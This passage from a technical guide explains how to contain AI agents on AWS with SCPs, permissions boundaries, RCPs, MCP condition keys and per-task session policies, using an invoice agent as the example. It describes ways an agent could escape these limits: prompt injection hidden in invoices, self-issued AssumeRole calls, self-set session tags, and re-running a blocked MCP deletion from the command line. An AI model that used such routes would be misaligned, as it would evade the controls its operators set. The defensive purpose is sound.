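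`DenyUnusedRegions` follows a sample from AWS. `NotAction` exempts four global services, whose requests AWS may handle in a Region the company doesn't otherwise use. Without the exemption, nobody in Ireland could manage IAM. The company must also exempt any other global services it needs, and Bedrock if its models run in several Regions.

`AgentServicesOnly` applies only to roles whose names begin with `agent-`. It denies them every service outside the list of ten, including services AWS has yet to release. Engineers in the same accounts can still use other services. Like any explicit deny, the statement also overrides grants made directly to an agent's session.

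`StayInOrganisation` keeps an account from leaving the organisation, which would free it from every SCP.

An SCP can also limit which models agents call. AWS's *Unlock new possibilities* compares two sample policies for this. The older one denies models from three named providers, so agents can use a fourth provider's models as soon as Bedrock offers them. The newer one uses `NotResource` to deny every model outside an approved list. The company could approve a handful of models and use each agent's permissions boundary to restrict it to some of them.

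### Making a boundary compulsory for every agent role

A second SCP, attached to the root, can stop anyone in any member account from creating an agent role without a boundary:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "RequireAgentBoundary",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": ["iam:CreateRole", "iam:PutRolePermissionsBoundary",
        "iam:AttachRolePolicy", "iam:PutRolePolicy"],
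      "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/agent-*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringNotLike": {"iam:PermissionsBoundary":
          "arn:aws:iam::*:policy/agent-*-boundary*"},
        "ArnNotLike": {"aws:PrincipalArn":
          "arn:aws:iam::*:role/security-admin"}
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "OnlyAgentRolesInAgentCore",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "iam:PassRole",
      "NotResource": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/agent-*",
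      "Condition": {"StringEquals":
        {"iam:PassedToService": "bedrock-agentcore.amazonaws.com"}}
    }
  ]
}
```

`RequireAgentBoundary` denies a request when the role's boundary doesn't match the approved pattern and the caller isn't the security team's role, `security-admin`. If a request to create a role sets no boundary, the key `iam:PermissionsBoundary` is missing. AWS treats a negative comparison such as `StringNotLike` as true when the key is missing, so the deny still applies.

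This statement depends on the role's name, so it doesn't cover an agent role that a developer calls `invoice-helper`. `OnlyAgentRolesInAgentCore` stops anyone from passing AgentCore a role whose name doesn't begin with `agent-`. It also blocks roles that AgentCore's own tools create under other names. Agents that run elsewhere, such as in Lambda or on a developer's laptop, need a similar rule or a regular search for roles without a boundary. AWS suggests tagging every agent role, for example with `Usage` set to `Agent`, so that the security team can list the roles and check them.

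The SCP also needs the denies that stop people from removing a boundary or editing its policy, with the same exemption for `security-admin`. In an SCP, the deny on editing must also cover `iam:CreatePolicy`. Otherwise, a developer could write a policy that allows everything, name it `agent-test-boundary` and use it as an approved boundary. A role's boundary must be in the same account as the role (unless it is an AWS managed policy), so the security team must create the approved policies in each account before anyone can build agents there.

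These rules also apply to CloudFormation's execution role, so CloudFormation can't create an agent role without an approved permissions boundary, even in a Region that someone bootstrapped without a boundary.

An SCP doesn't add boundaries to existing roles, so an `agent-` role without one keeps its permissions. Until it has an approved boundary, only the security team can attach more policies to it. The SCP also allows any boundary that matches the pattern, so the pipeline's own boundary still has to ensure that each agent gets the right one.

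### Exempting the security team's role

The condition key `aws:PrincipalArn` contains the role's ARN even when a role session makes the request, so the exemption for `security-admin` covers all of that role's sessions. AWS advises against putting a session's ARN in this condition. An ARN ending in `:root` would exempt only the account's root user here, though in a bucket policy's `Principal` element it means the whole account.

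An exemption is dangerous if other people can meet its conditions. If the SCP exempted `role/security-*`, a developer who can create roles could create `security-test` and use it to remove the invoice agent's boundary. Exempting only the exact role name is still unsafe in an account where that role doesn't exist yet. The ARN in the SCP has an asterisk in place of the account number, so a developer could create a role with that name in the account and it would be exempt.

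AWS publishes a sample SCP that protects an administrator role by denying ten IAM actions on it, including changes to its policies and its trust policy. The sample doesn't deny `iam:CreateRole`, so a company that copies it should add that action. The security team then has to create `security-admin` in each new account before the SCP applies to that account. The role's trust policy should name only the team's own identities, because an agent that can assume it is exempt too.

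Exemptions by tag are harder to control. AWS used to suggest a tag that exempted its holder from a limit on outside S3 buckets, but now describes wrongly applied tags as a security risk of that design. The key `aws:PrincipalTag` also includes session tags, which a program with the right permission can set when it starts a session. An agent that starts its own sessions might therefore be able to exempt itself.

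### Resource control policies and grants made to a session

Resource control policies (RCPs) attach to the same organisation tree as SCPs, but they limit access to the organisation's resources instead of limiting what its principals can do. They apply to anyone who requests access, including people outside the organisation. AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* states that they apply even when a resource's own policy gives everyone full access.

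RCPs can therefore close the gap that lets a bucket policy bypass an agent's boundary by naming its session, but only where the company writes an explicit deny. This RCP keeps every agent role out of `payroll`:

```json
{"Version": "2012-10-17", "Statement": [{
  "Sid": "NoAgentsInPayroll", "Effect": "Deny", "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "s3:*",
  "Resource": ["arn:aws:s3:::payroll", "arn:aws:s3:::payroll/*"],
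  "Condition": {"ArnLike":
    {"aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/agent-*"}}}]}
```

Even if the bucket's policy names the session `agent-invoice/run-0417`, AWS refuses the request because `aws:PrincipalArn` contains the role's ARN. The invoice agent's boundary already has an explicit deny covering `payroll`, but the RCP also stops agents whose boundaries lack one, and it keeps working if someone removes a boundary.

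The weakness of naming protected resources in a resource control policy (RCP) is that the company has to know which ones need protection. A new bucket of personnel files stays open to a direct grant until someone adds it to the RCP. With `NotResource`, the RCP could deny agents access to every bucket outside a list, but that list would have to include the buckets used by every agent in the accounts the RCP covers.

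An RCP can also block a supplier's agent that runs in the supplier's own account, which neither an SCP nor a boundary can do. The RCP denies requests in which `aws:PrincipalOrgID`, the identifier of the caller's organisation, does not match the company's. It needs an exception for AWS services, or CloudTrail may be unable to save logs to the company's bucket.

RCPs cover 25 services, including S3, DynamoDB, Secrets Manager and KMS. *AWS RCP Support by Service*, which the security company Native last checked on 11 August 2026, lists Bedrock and Lambda among the unsupported services. An RCP therefore can't stop an agent's session from running a Lambda function whose policy allows it, but `AgentServicesOnly` can, because Lambda isn't on its list of allowed services.

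RCPs also don't limit service-linked roles, resources in the management account or the encryption keys that AWS manages for its services, such as the one for Lambda. They have less room for rules than SCPs. Each level can have up to five RCPs, including AWS's default RCP, and each can be up to 5,120 characters long.

### Condition keys for requests through AWS's MCP servers

The rules so far identify an agent by its role. That doesn't work for a coding assistant that uses a developer's own role, because any limit on the role also limits the developer. AWS marks some requests made through such assistants, and policies can check for that mark.

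Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other programs. A program that offers tools in this way is an MCP server. AWS launched four servers of its own in preview in late 2025, one of which lets an agent call more than 15,000 AWS operations. These servers add two condition keys to the requests they send on:

- `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true if the request came through any MCP server that AWS manages.
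- `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` names the server, for example `eks-mcp.amazonaws.com` for the one that works with EKS, AWS's service for running containers.

AWS sets the keys itself, so the agent can't forge them. A company can use the first one in an SCP to stop agents from deleting data through these servers, while developers keep the ability to delete it themselves:

```json
{"Sid": "NoDeletionViaMCP", "Effect": "Deny",
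  "Action": ["s3:Delete*", "s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration",
    "dynamodb:*Delete*", "dynamodb:BatchWriteItem"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {"Bool": {"aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true"}}}
```

AWS's sample denies only `s3:DeleteObject` and `s3:DeleteBucket`, so it doesn't stop an agent from overwriting a file. Some other actions can delete data without "Delete" in their names. `s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration` can set files to expire, and `dynamodb:BatchWriteItem` can remove records as well as write them.

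To block these servers completely, a company can deny every action under the same condition. Sonrai Security's *Enforcing AI Governance Across AWS Organizations* reports a test in which such an SCP blocked a call through AWS's server. Companies that blocked the servers earlier should check their policies, because denies on the actions AWS has retired, such as `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`, no longer have any effect.

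A rule about a particular MCP server needs both `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP`. An earlier AWS sample policy was meant to restrict agents to the EKS server for work in EKS. It denies every EKS request in which `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` is not `eks-mcp.amazonaws.com`. A developer's direct request doesn't have that key, so the negative comparison is true and AWS denies that request too. In an SCP, this mistake would lock people out of EKS in every account the SCP applies to. AWS's later version applies the deny only when `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is also true, which limits it to requests from AWS's MCP servers.

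Much agent traffic carries neither key. If AWS refuses a coding assistant's deletion request through an MCP server, the assistant may be able to run the same deletion from the command line or in a short script, using the developer's credentials. That request looks like an ordinary one from the developer. MCP servers that a company runs itself don't add the keys either, even if AWS wrote the software. These servers can instead set a session tag, such as `AccessType` with the value `AI`, for policies to check, but those policies then depend on the server's code to set the tag correctly.

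The invoice agent's requests are also unmarked, because its code calls AWS directly through the software development kit. For an agent with its own role, the role's ARN is a better test because it covers every request made under that role. Giving a coding assistant a separate role brings its command-line requests under the same rules, as long as it can't also access the developer's credentials.

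## Narrowing each task with session policies

The invoice agent's role has the same boundary and SCPs on every run. They let the agent read every file in `invoices-in` because it will need them all over a year, but most tasks concern a single supplier. If one supplier's invoice contains a hidden instruction to look up a competitor's prices, neither the boundary nor the SCPs stop the agent from opening the competitor's invoices.

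A session policy can limit an agent's permissions to those a single task needs. A program passes the policy to AWS when it calls AssumeRole, and the policy applies only to the session that the call creates. Like a permissions boundary, a session policy grants nothing. If someone writes it too broadly, the boundary still limits what the agent can do.

### Issuing credentials for one task

Some program has to choose the session policy, and it should not be the agent. In the invoice example, this credential issuer is a short Lambda function with its own role, `invoice-issuer`, and no language model. Each task follows these steps:

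1. The company's mail system saves a new invoice as `supplier-204/inv-8841.pdf` in `invoices-in` and sends the issuer that path.
2. The issuer checks that `supplier-204` is on the company's list of suppliers and writes the session policy for that supplier.
3. The issuer calls AssumeRole on `agent-invoice` with the policy and a duration of 15 minutes.
4. AWS returns temporary credentials for the new session.
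5. The issuer starts the agent and passes the credentials and the path to the agent's code.
6. The agent reads the invoice and writes the record. The credentials expire after 15 minutes, whether or not it has finished.

In Python, the third step is one call:

```python
response = sts.assume_role(
    RoleArn="arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/agent-invoice",
    RoleSessionName="inv-8841",
    Policy=json.dumps(session_policy),
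    DurationSeconds=900)
```

The session name appears in CloudTrail, so an investigator can later match each request to an invoice.

The check in the second step prevents a sender from widening the policy. If the issuer copied the supplier's name from an email without checking it, a sender who gave the name `*` would get a session that could read every supplier's folder. The issuer should also keep the credentials out of the text the model reads, because a model could repeat a secret key in a log or a message.

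### A session policy for one supplier

For this task, the issuer passes the following policy:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::invoices-in/supplier-204/*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "dynamodb:PutItem",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:dynamodb:eu-west-1:111122223333:table/Invoices",
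      "Condition": {"ForAllValues:StringEquals":
        {"dynamodb:LeadingKeys": ["supplier-204"]}}
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "bedrock:InvokeModel",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock:eu-west-1::foundation-model/MODEL-ID"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement covers only the supplier's folder. The second lets the agent write records only for that supplier. This works if the table's partition key, the field DynamoDB uses to divide its records, is the supplier's identifier. The third repeats the boundary's rule on models, because a session policy has to allow everything the task needs. Without that statement, the agent could open the invoice but not send its text to the model.

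The session policy leaves out `dynamodb:UpdateItem`, which the boundary allows for corrections. If the application team has added that action to the role's policy, the issuer can include it in the session policy when finance asks for a correction and omit it for new invoices.

Like a boundary, a session policy doesn't prevent the agent from recording a wrong amount for `supplier-204`. Catching that error requires a different kind of control, such as a rule on individual tool calls.

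### Why the agent must not start its own sessions

A session policy belongs to one session and does not restrict the program that uses it. If the agent could call AssumeRole on `agent-invoice`, it could simply call it again without a policy and get everything that the role and its boundary allow. A trust policy can require the caller to set particular session tags, but IAM has had no condition that requires a session policy. The company therefore has to control who can make the call. The role's new trust policy names only the issuer:

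```json
{"Version": "2012-10-17", "Statement": [{"Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/invoice-issuer"},
  "Action": ["sts:AssumeRole", "sts:TagSession"]}]}
```

Until now, `agent-invoice` has also been the agent's execution role. That has to change, because the hosting service gives the execution role's credentials to the agent's code. The agent could use them to read any invoice and ignore the narrower session.

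The security team therefore creates a second role, `agent-invoice-host`, for AgentCore to run the agent under. This role can fetch the agent's program and write logs, but it has no access to invoices, and its own boundary prevents later edits from granting any. `agent-invoice` keeps the data permissions and the existing boundary. That boundary can still deny `sts:AssumeRole`, since only the issuer calls it.

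The issuer becomes the sensitive part of the set-up because anyone who controls it can start a session of `agent-invoice` without a restrictive session policy, though the boundary still applies. The issuer's permissions should cover little more than assuming that one role, starting the agent and writing its own logs. Parkinson and colleagues' proposal for "elastic least privilege" relies on a similar issuer. They argue that such a component is small and precise enough for formal verification, a mathematical check that a program follows its rules.

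### AWS's workaround for AgentCore

AgentCore has no setting for passing a narrower policy each time it invokes the agent, though that would be simpler. AWS states that an execution role's permissions apply to everything the agent does and "cannot be scoped down per-invocation at the runtime configuration level".

AWS's workaround is for the agent's own code to call AssumeRole before it uses a tool. In AWS's sample, code running under the execution role assumes a second role, `AgentDataRole`, for one hour and passes the managed policy ReadOnlyAccess as the session policy. An agent with several tools can get separate credentials for each. AWS recommends limiting the execution role to the permissions every operation needs, such as writing logs, plus permission to assume the data role.

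This arrangement helps if the model can act only through tools whose code the company wrote. A model that chooses the wrong tool or follows a malicious instruction still gets only that tool's permissions. The arrangement does not help much if the model can run shell commands or if someone has tampered with a tool's software, because the model or the tool could then use the execution role to assume `AgentDataRole` with no session policy. Issuing the credentials from a program outside the agent avoids this problem, but the company then has another program to maintain.

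Teams that use a ready-made coding assistant, such as Kiro or Claude Code, can choose which role it uses but can't add a session policy to its calls, so its limits have to come from that role and its permissions boundary. A company that runs its own MCP server can still put session policies in the server's code.

### Limits on policy size and session duration

AWS has long applied the following limits to AssumeRole. It raised several related IAM quotas in 2026, so a team should check the current AssumeRole reference before relying on these numbers.

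| Item | Limit |
|---|---|
| Session policy text in the call | One document of up to 2,048 characters |
| Managed policies that the call can name | 10 |
| Session tags | 50 |
| Session duration | From 15 minutes up to the role's own maximum, which can be at most 12 hours |
| Session duration with role chaining | One hour |

AWS also compresses the policies and tags into a packed format with a separate size limit, so a call can fail even if its text is short enough. The response to a successful call includes the percentage of that limit the call used.

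The policy for `supplier-204` has about 450 characters without white space. A task that covers dozens of suppliers could exceed the 2,048-character limit if the issuer listed every folder. Naming a managed policy saves space, and AWS's sample does this with ReadOnlyAccess, which is far longer than the limit. But somebody has to create a managed policy in advance, so it suits a type of task better than a single invoice.

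Role chaining means using one role's credentials to assume another, and AWS limits the resulting session to one hour. The issuer chains roles when it uses `invoice-issuer` to assume `agent-invoice`, so the limit applies even if `agent-invoice` has a longer maximum. AWS's sample also chains roles and requests the full hour. AWS's guidance for agent builders recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes, which fits within the limit.

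A session lasts at least 15 minutes, so if the agent finishes an invoice in two minutes, its credentials still work for another thirteen. For a task that takes longer than an hour, the issuer has to create a new session, and it should first check that the task is still open. Otherwise an agent could keep its access indefinitely by asking for renewals.

### Session policies compared with session tags

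The issuer can also attach session tags in the AssumeRole call, such as `supplier` with the value `supplier-204`. A tag has no effect until a policy refers to it. The policy on `agent-invoice` could use the tag like this:

```json
{"Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::invoices-in/${aws:PrincipalTag/supplier}/*"}
```

One permanent policy then gives each session access to a different folder.

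| | Session policy | Session tag |
|---|---|---|
| What the issuer sends | The full rule | A value for an existing rule |
| Where the rule is | In the issuer's code | In the role's policy or boundary |
| If the issuer forgets it | The session gets everything the role and boundary allow | The statement matches no folder, and AWS refuses the request |
| Best use | Tasks that need different actions | Tasks that need the same actions on different data |

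The third row is a good reason to use tags for the supplier's folder. The refusal depends on the role itself having no `supplier` tag, because AWS would use the role's tag when the session has none. It also depends on nobody attaching a broader policy to the role. The security team can guard against a broader policy by putting the tagged folder in the boundary, which the application team can't edit.

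An agent that could tag its own sessions could tag them with any supplier, so only the issuer should have `sts:TagSession`. A company can use a tag to select the folder and a session policy to select the actions, so a mistake in one leaves the other in force.

### Service, transaction and user identities

AWS divides the limits on an agent among several identities that are active at the same time. Besides the agent's own entry in a directory, AWS distinguishes the following:

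| Identity | What it represents | Limits that belong there | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service identity | The role that the agent uses | Broad limits, in the role's policies and boundary | `agent-invoice` and its boundary |
| Transaction identity | One call to the agent | Limits for one operation, in session policies, session tags and conditions | The session `inv-8841` |
| User identity | The person the agent acts for | Limits based on that person's access, which the resource checks | None, because the agent acts for no individual user |

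The user's identity would matter if employees could ask the agent questions. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes AWS's example of an agent that serves sales and finance departments. Employees log in, and their tokens record their department. AgentCore checks the token before the request reaches the agent, then passes the information on to services such as DynamoDB and Salesforce, which return only the records the employee may see.

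AWS claims that no manipulation of the prompt can bypass these limits, but that depends on the service enforcing them. In Bedrock Knowledge Bases, which supplies documents to models, the application filters documents by department instead. For stricter separation, AWS recommends separate knowledge bases with their own IAM policies.

The AWS IAM Credential Broker is a tool for acting on a user's behalf outside AWS. According to ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場*, it has been in preview since 29 November 2026 and supplies tokens for systems such as Snowflake, Salesforce and Microsoft Azure. It doesn't replace the credential issuer described above, which provides role sessions for use inside AWS. After the user has approved access once, the broker renews tokens automatically, which is convenient but means that access can outlast the task.

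An agent limited only by its user's permissions can also have more access than its task needs. An accountant may have access to every supplier's invoices, but an agent reading one invoice for her needs access to only one folder.

### Predicting what a task will need

The issuer can easily choose a policy for an invoice, because the file's path identifies the supplier and every invoice needs the same three actions. A policy is much harder to choose for a general assistant that gets a request such as "find out why costs rose in March". The assistant might need the accounts, the contracts or somebody's email, and may not know which until it has started.

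Noyan (2026), an independent researcher, tested whether a model outside the agent could predict which permissions a task needs in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. The test used 600 written tasks from six departments of an invented company, each labeled with the permissions it needed out of a possible 15. The system granted a permission only if the department's role allowed it, a classifier predicted that the task needed it, and no company rule prohibited the combination.

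Noyan trained one classifier, RoBERTa-large, a small language model with 355 million parameters, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general model that was given only six examples. Both models gave a confidence value for each permission, and Noyan set higher thresholds for riskier permissions.

| Result on the 100 test tasks | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
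|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one unnecessary permission | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks that lacked a necessary permission | 21% | 11% |
| Average precision (the share of granted permissions that were necessary) | 0.897 | 0.842 |

Task-level limits removed far more access than role-level limits. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk and compared each system with one that granted all 15. The departments' roles alone removed 27.9% of the total weight, and adding the trained classifier raised this to 84.4%. But the measure includes necessary permissions that the classifier removed by mistake, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

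Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for practical use: fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a necessary permission, and precision had to be at least 0.90. Neither model met this standard at any of the six threshold settings. Haiku's lowest rate of tasks with missing permissions was 10%, with a precision of 0.697. RoBERTa-large passed 0.90 precision at two settings, but at least 21% of tasks then lacked a necessary permission. Noyan's description of the method as "potentially deployable" therefore seems generous for a system that blocks requests, although the classifier could already be useful for logging suspicious ones.

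Missing permissions, which blocked work, would also be hard to fix one at a time because they were spread across 12 of the 15 permissions. By contrast, reading databases, email and the company wiki accounted for 58% of excess permissions. A fixed list for external email reduced the share of tasks with a missing permission only from 21% to 18%. With the classifier bypassed, the rules against combinations were a poor fallback. They removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted access in three departments but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

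IAM would probably make the prediction harder, because Noyan's 15 permissions include some as broad as reading a database, whereas an IAM policy has to name the actions and should preferably name the table too.

Granting extra permissions to solve this may be risky. In their paper on elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that an estimate of a task's needs can be too narrow or too broad, and they cite Yang and colleagues' finding that 6 of 11 agents often chose over-privileged tools.

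Parkinson and colleagues found that on most models, privilege labels mainly delay the choice of a powerful tool until the agent has tried the standard tools. With a session policy, by contrast, a powerful tool fails if the session lacks the permission it needs.

Elastic least privilege is an attempt to avoid predicting everything in advance. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and requests more as it works, within limits set by its owner. Each addition expires and uses up part of a budget. The cost rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out. If `φ` is the share of that combination the agent already has, Parkinson and colleagues multiply the cost by:

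```text
s = 1 / (1 − φ)
```

The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three properties and 3 with two. The issuer refuses the third. Nobody has yet shown that agents would use such a budget sensibly, and the researchers present the idea as a proposal to test.

A company can apply the basic idea with AssumeRole. Suppose `supplier-204` has bought another company, and its new invoice refers to an old one in the folder `supplier-117`. AWS refuses the agent's request for the old invoice, so the agent's code asks the issuer for access. The issuer can grant it if finance has recorded the takeover, and otherwise can ask a person to decide. Parkinson and colleagues recommend explaining the request to this person using facts the issuer holds, because a malicious instruction could have shaped the agent's own explanation.

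AWS can't widen an existing session, so the issuer has to create a second one. The agent then holds both sets of credentials until the first expires, and can do anything that either session allows. The text it has read also stays in the model's context after the credentials expire. The company should start each supplier's task with an empty context. Otherwise, an instruction hidden in one supplier's invoice could still influence the agent when it has access to the next supplier's folder.

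### IAM for Agents and agents that share a role

Session names and tags distinguish one task from another only if the issuer sets them correctly. AWS now offers identities that it assigns itself. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that AWS announced IAM for Agents at its re:Invent conference, which gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. The article doesn't explain how the feature works.

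Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* doesn't use that name but probably describes the same preview. With this preview, AWS can distinguish agents that share a role, basing each identity on evidence about the program from the service that runs it. Companies can refer to these identities in access policies, and CloudTrail can attribute actions to a particular agent.

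The credentials follow SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software. *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026) reports that the Security Token Service compares the program's environment with a template before issuing them. Each is either a signed token that lasts up to an hour or a certificate that lasts 12 hours by default, which an administrator can shorten to one hour. The preview works with AgentCore and EKS.

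If several copies of the invoice agent shared `agent-invoice`, these identities could show which copy read a file. The copies would still all have the same permissions until a policy treated them differently.

None of the three articles explains how the new identities interact with permissions boundaries. The agents still share a role, so the role's boundary probably limits them all. The effect is less clear when a bucket policy grants access directly to one of the new identities. If AWS treats this like a grant to a role session, the grant would bypass the boundary within the same account. A team should check AWS's documentation for the preview, then test such a grant on an empty bucket that the boundary neither allows nor explicitly denies.

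## A worked example of which layer stops which request

With the session policy added, four policies limit every request that the invoice agent makes under `agent-invoice`: the role's identity-based policy, the boundary, the session policy and the SCP on the `Agents` OU. They overlap for only some requests. This example shows where, using ten requests that the agent might make in the session `inv-8841`, which the issuer started to process one invoice from `supplier-204`.

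### Ten requests with every limit in place

In the table, "omits" means that no statement in the policy allows the request, which is an implicit deny, and "forbids" means that a statement explicitly denies it. The role's policy is still the original one, with three actions. The example assumes that no resource-based policy grants the agent anything, and leaves out the RCP on `payroll`.

| Request | Role's policy | Boundary | Session policy | SCP | Decision |
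|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read `supplier-204/inv-8841.pdf` | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| Send its text to the approved model | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| Write a record for `supplier-204` | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| Read an invoice in the `supplier-117` folder | Allows | Allows | Omits | Allows | Refused |
| Correct a record with `dynamodb:UpdateItem` | Omits | Allows | Omits | Allows | Refused |
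| Delete `inv-8841.pdf` | Omits | Forbids | Omits | Allows | Refused |
| Read a file in `payroll` | Omits | Forbids | Omits | Allows | Refused |
| Create a role | Omits | Forbids | Omits | Forbids | Refused |
| Turn off CloudTrail | Omits | Omits | Omits | Forbids | Refused |
| Call the approved model in `us-east-1` | Omits | Forbids | Omits | Forbids | Refused |

AWS allows the three requests that the task needs and refuses the other seven. All four policies would stop the agent from creating a role, but only the session policy keeps it out of the `supplier-117` folder.

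Suppose only one of the four policies restricted requests and the other three allowed everything. The session policy would block all seven requests, the role's policy six, the boundary five and the SCP three. The session policy can be much tighter than the SCP because it applies to one task rather than a whole OU.

### One fault at a time

| Fault | Decisions that change | What the agent gains |
|---|---|---|
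| An engineer attaches AdministratorAccess to the role | 0 | Nothing |
| The issuer omits the session policy | 1 | Other suppliers' invoices |
| Someone removes the boundary | 0 | Nothing |
| Someone detaches the SCP but leaves FullAWSAccess | 0 | Nothing |

One missing line in the issuer's code is enough to omit the session policy, and AWS doesn't treat this as an error. It instead creates a default session policy that adds no restriction (AWS, 2025). The agent then works normally, with access to every folder.

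The other faults are just as hard to notice. If someone removes the boundary, the agent behaves exactly as before, so nobody has a reason to investigate. The fault can stay in place for months until a second fault exposes it.

Detaching FullAWSAccess instead of the SCP would block all the agent's normal actions. That would change three decisions, more than any fault in the table does, and someone would notice within minutes.

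A fifth fault leaves all four policies untouched. Suppose the owner of `invoices-in` writes a bucket policy that grants read access to everyone, with a condition that the role is `agent-invoice`. This counts as a direct grant to the session, so the session policy's implicit deny no longer keeps the agent out of `supplier-117`. The issuer can prevent this by adding an explicit deny to the session policy:

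```json
{"Effect": "Deny", "Action": "s3:*",
  "NotResource": "arn:aws:s3:::invoices-in/supplier-204/*"}
```

### Two faults together

| Faults | Decisions that change | What the agent gains |
|---|---|---|
| AdministratorAccess and no session policy | 2 | Other suppliers' invoices, and correcting records |
| AdministratorAccess and no boundary | 0 | Nothing |
| AdministratorAccess and no SCP | 0 | Nothing |
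| No session policy and no boundary | 1 | Other suppliers' invoices |
| No session policy and no SCP | 1 | Other suppliers' invoices |
| No boundary and no SCP | 0 | Nothing |

The session policy alone refuses everything outside the task, which limits the harm from two faults here. The boundary's value becomes clear only when the session policy is missing. With AdministratorAccess attached and no session policy, the boundary still keeps the agent from deleting invoices and reading `payroll`. If someone removes the boundary too, the agent can do both, and four of the ten decisions have changed.

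Many agents run without a session policy because not every team will write an issuer. For these agents, attaching AdministratorAccess allows one more of the example requests if the role has a boundary and three more if it doesn't.

These counts depend on the choice of requests, so they do not measure how likely harm is. An eleventh request could be `sts:AssumeRole` on an administrator role whose trust policy names the whole account. If the agent's role had AdministratorAccess attached and the boundary and session policy were removed, nothing would stop this request, because the SCP allows agents to use STS. After the agent assumed the administrator role, the SCP's rules for roles whose names begin with `agent-` would also no longer apply to it.

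### Whether a second layer doubles the protection

At re:Invent 2026, AWS presented its controls for agents as "Trust in Depth", which ITPro likens to the older practice of layering security controls. An extra layer does not necessarily double the protection.

For some requests, an extra layer adds no protection. The agent's access to `supplier-117` depends only on the session policy, because the boundary and the SCP were not meant to separate suppliers.

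Where two layers forbid the same request, the gain can be far more than double. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each layer has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong in a given month. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. But some faults affect both layers at once. If `q` is the chance of a shared fault, and `r` is each layer's chance of a separate fault when no shared fault occurs, then:

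```text
P(both fail) = q + (1 − q) × r²
```

| Share of each layer's faults that also affect the other | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| One in ten | About 1 in 925 |
| Half | About 1 in 199 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

A second layer therefore doubles the protection only if about half of the faults are shared, and it adds none if all of them are. Even if only one fault in ten affects both layers, they fail together about eleven times as often as they would if their faults were unrelated.

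### How one pipeline or template can break several layers

Two layers are independent if no single person, program or file can break both. In the invoice example, the application team's `invoice-deploy` pipeline controls the role's policy, the security team controls the boundary, and the Organizations administrators control the SCP. Any of these three groups could own the issuer's code.

If the application team also releases the issuer through `invoice-deploy`, one bad release can attach AdministratorAccess and drop the session policy. The table counts these as two faults, but here a single release causes both and changes two decisions. If the pipeline deploys through a CloudFormation role that still has its default AdministratorAccess, and no SCP protects boundaries, the same release can also remove the boundary, and four decisions then change. A separate pipeline for the issuer, run by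 the security team, would prevent such a release from dropping the session policy.

A shared template can cause the same problem even if each policy has a different owner. Suppose the teams generate all their policies from one file, which contains the bucket's name, and someone enters an asterisk in place of `invoices-in`:

```text
Role's policy:    arn:aws:s3:::*/*
Boundary:         arn:aws:s3:::*/*    (in the Allow and in the Deny's exception)
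Session policy:   arn:aws:s3:::*/supplier-204/*
```

The role's policy and the boundary now both allow the agent to read any file in any bucket. The boundary's explicit deny doesn't help, because its list of exceptions uses the same name. The session policy still limits the agent to `supplier-204`, because the issuer takes the supplier's name from the invoice's path, not the template.

If the issuer then omits the session policy, the agent can read `payroll`. A separately written boundary would have prevented the read, even with AdministratorAccess on the role. The RCP on `payroll` would still prevent it, provided the Organizations administrators didn't generate the RCP from the same file. A similar risk arises when one coding agent drafts both the role's policy and the boundary from one description of the job, because the same misunderstanding can end up in both.

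All four layers also depend on AWS evaluating them correctly. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that customers who get their infrastructure, agent hosting and security controls from one provider still need ways to test that the controls work. She was giving an opinion about cloud providers in general and did not report a fault in IAM.

### The cost of maintaining four policies

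Every change to the agent's job can require several edits:

| Change | Policies to edit |
|---|---|
| Let the agent correct records | Role's policy and session policy |
| Add a bucket for credit notes | Role's policy, boundary (in two statements) and session policy |
| Switch to another model | Role's policy, boundary and session policy |
| Send email through Amazon SES, AWS's email service | All four |

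If someone forgets to edit a policy, AWS usually refuses the request. That is safe, but it also causes the kind of outage that leads an engineer to attach AdministratorAccess as a quick fix. Having four policies to check makes the right fix slower to find, which may make the quick one more tempting.

Some evidence suggests that companies avoid this work. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Most thought restricting AI's access was more important than foreseeing every threat. But only a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least common choice. Instructions and constraints built into the AI ranked near the top.

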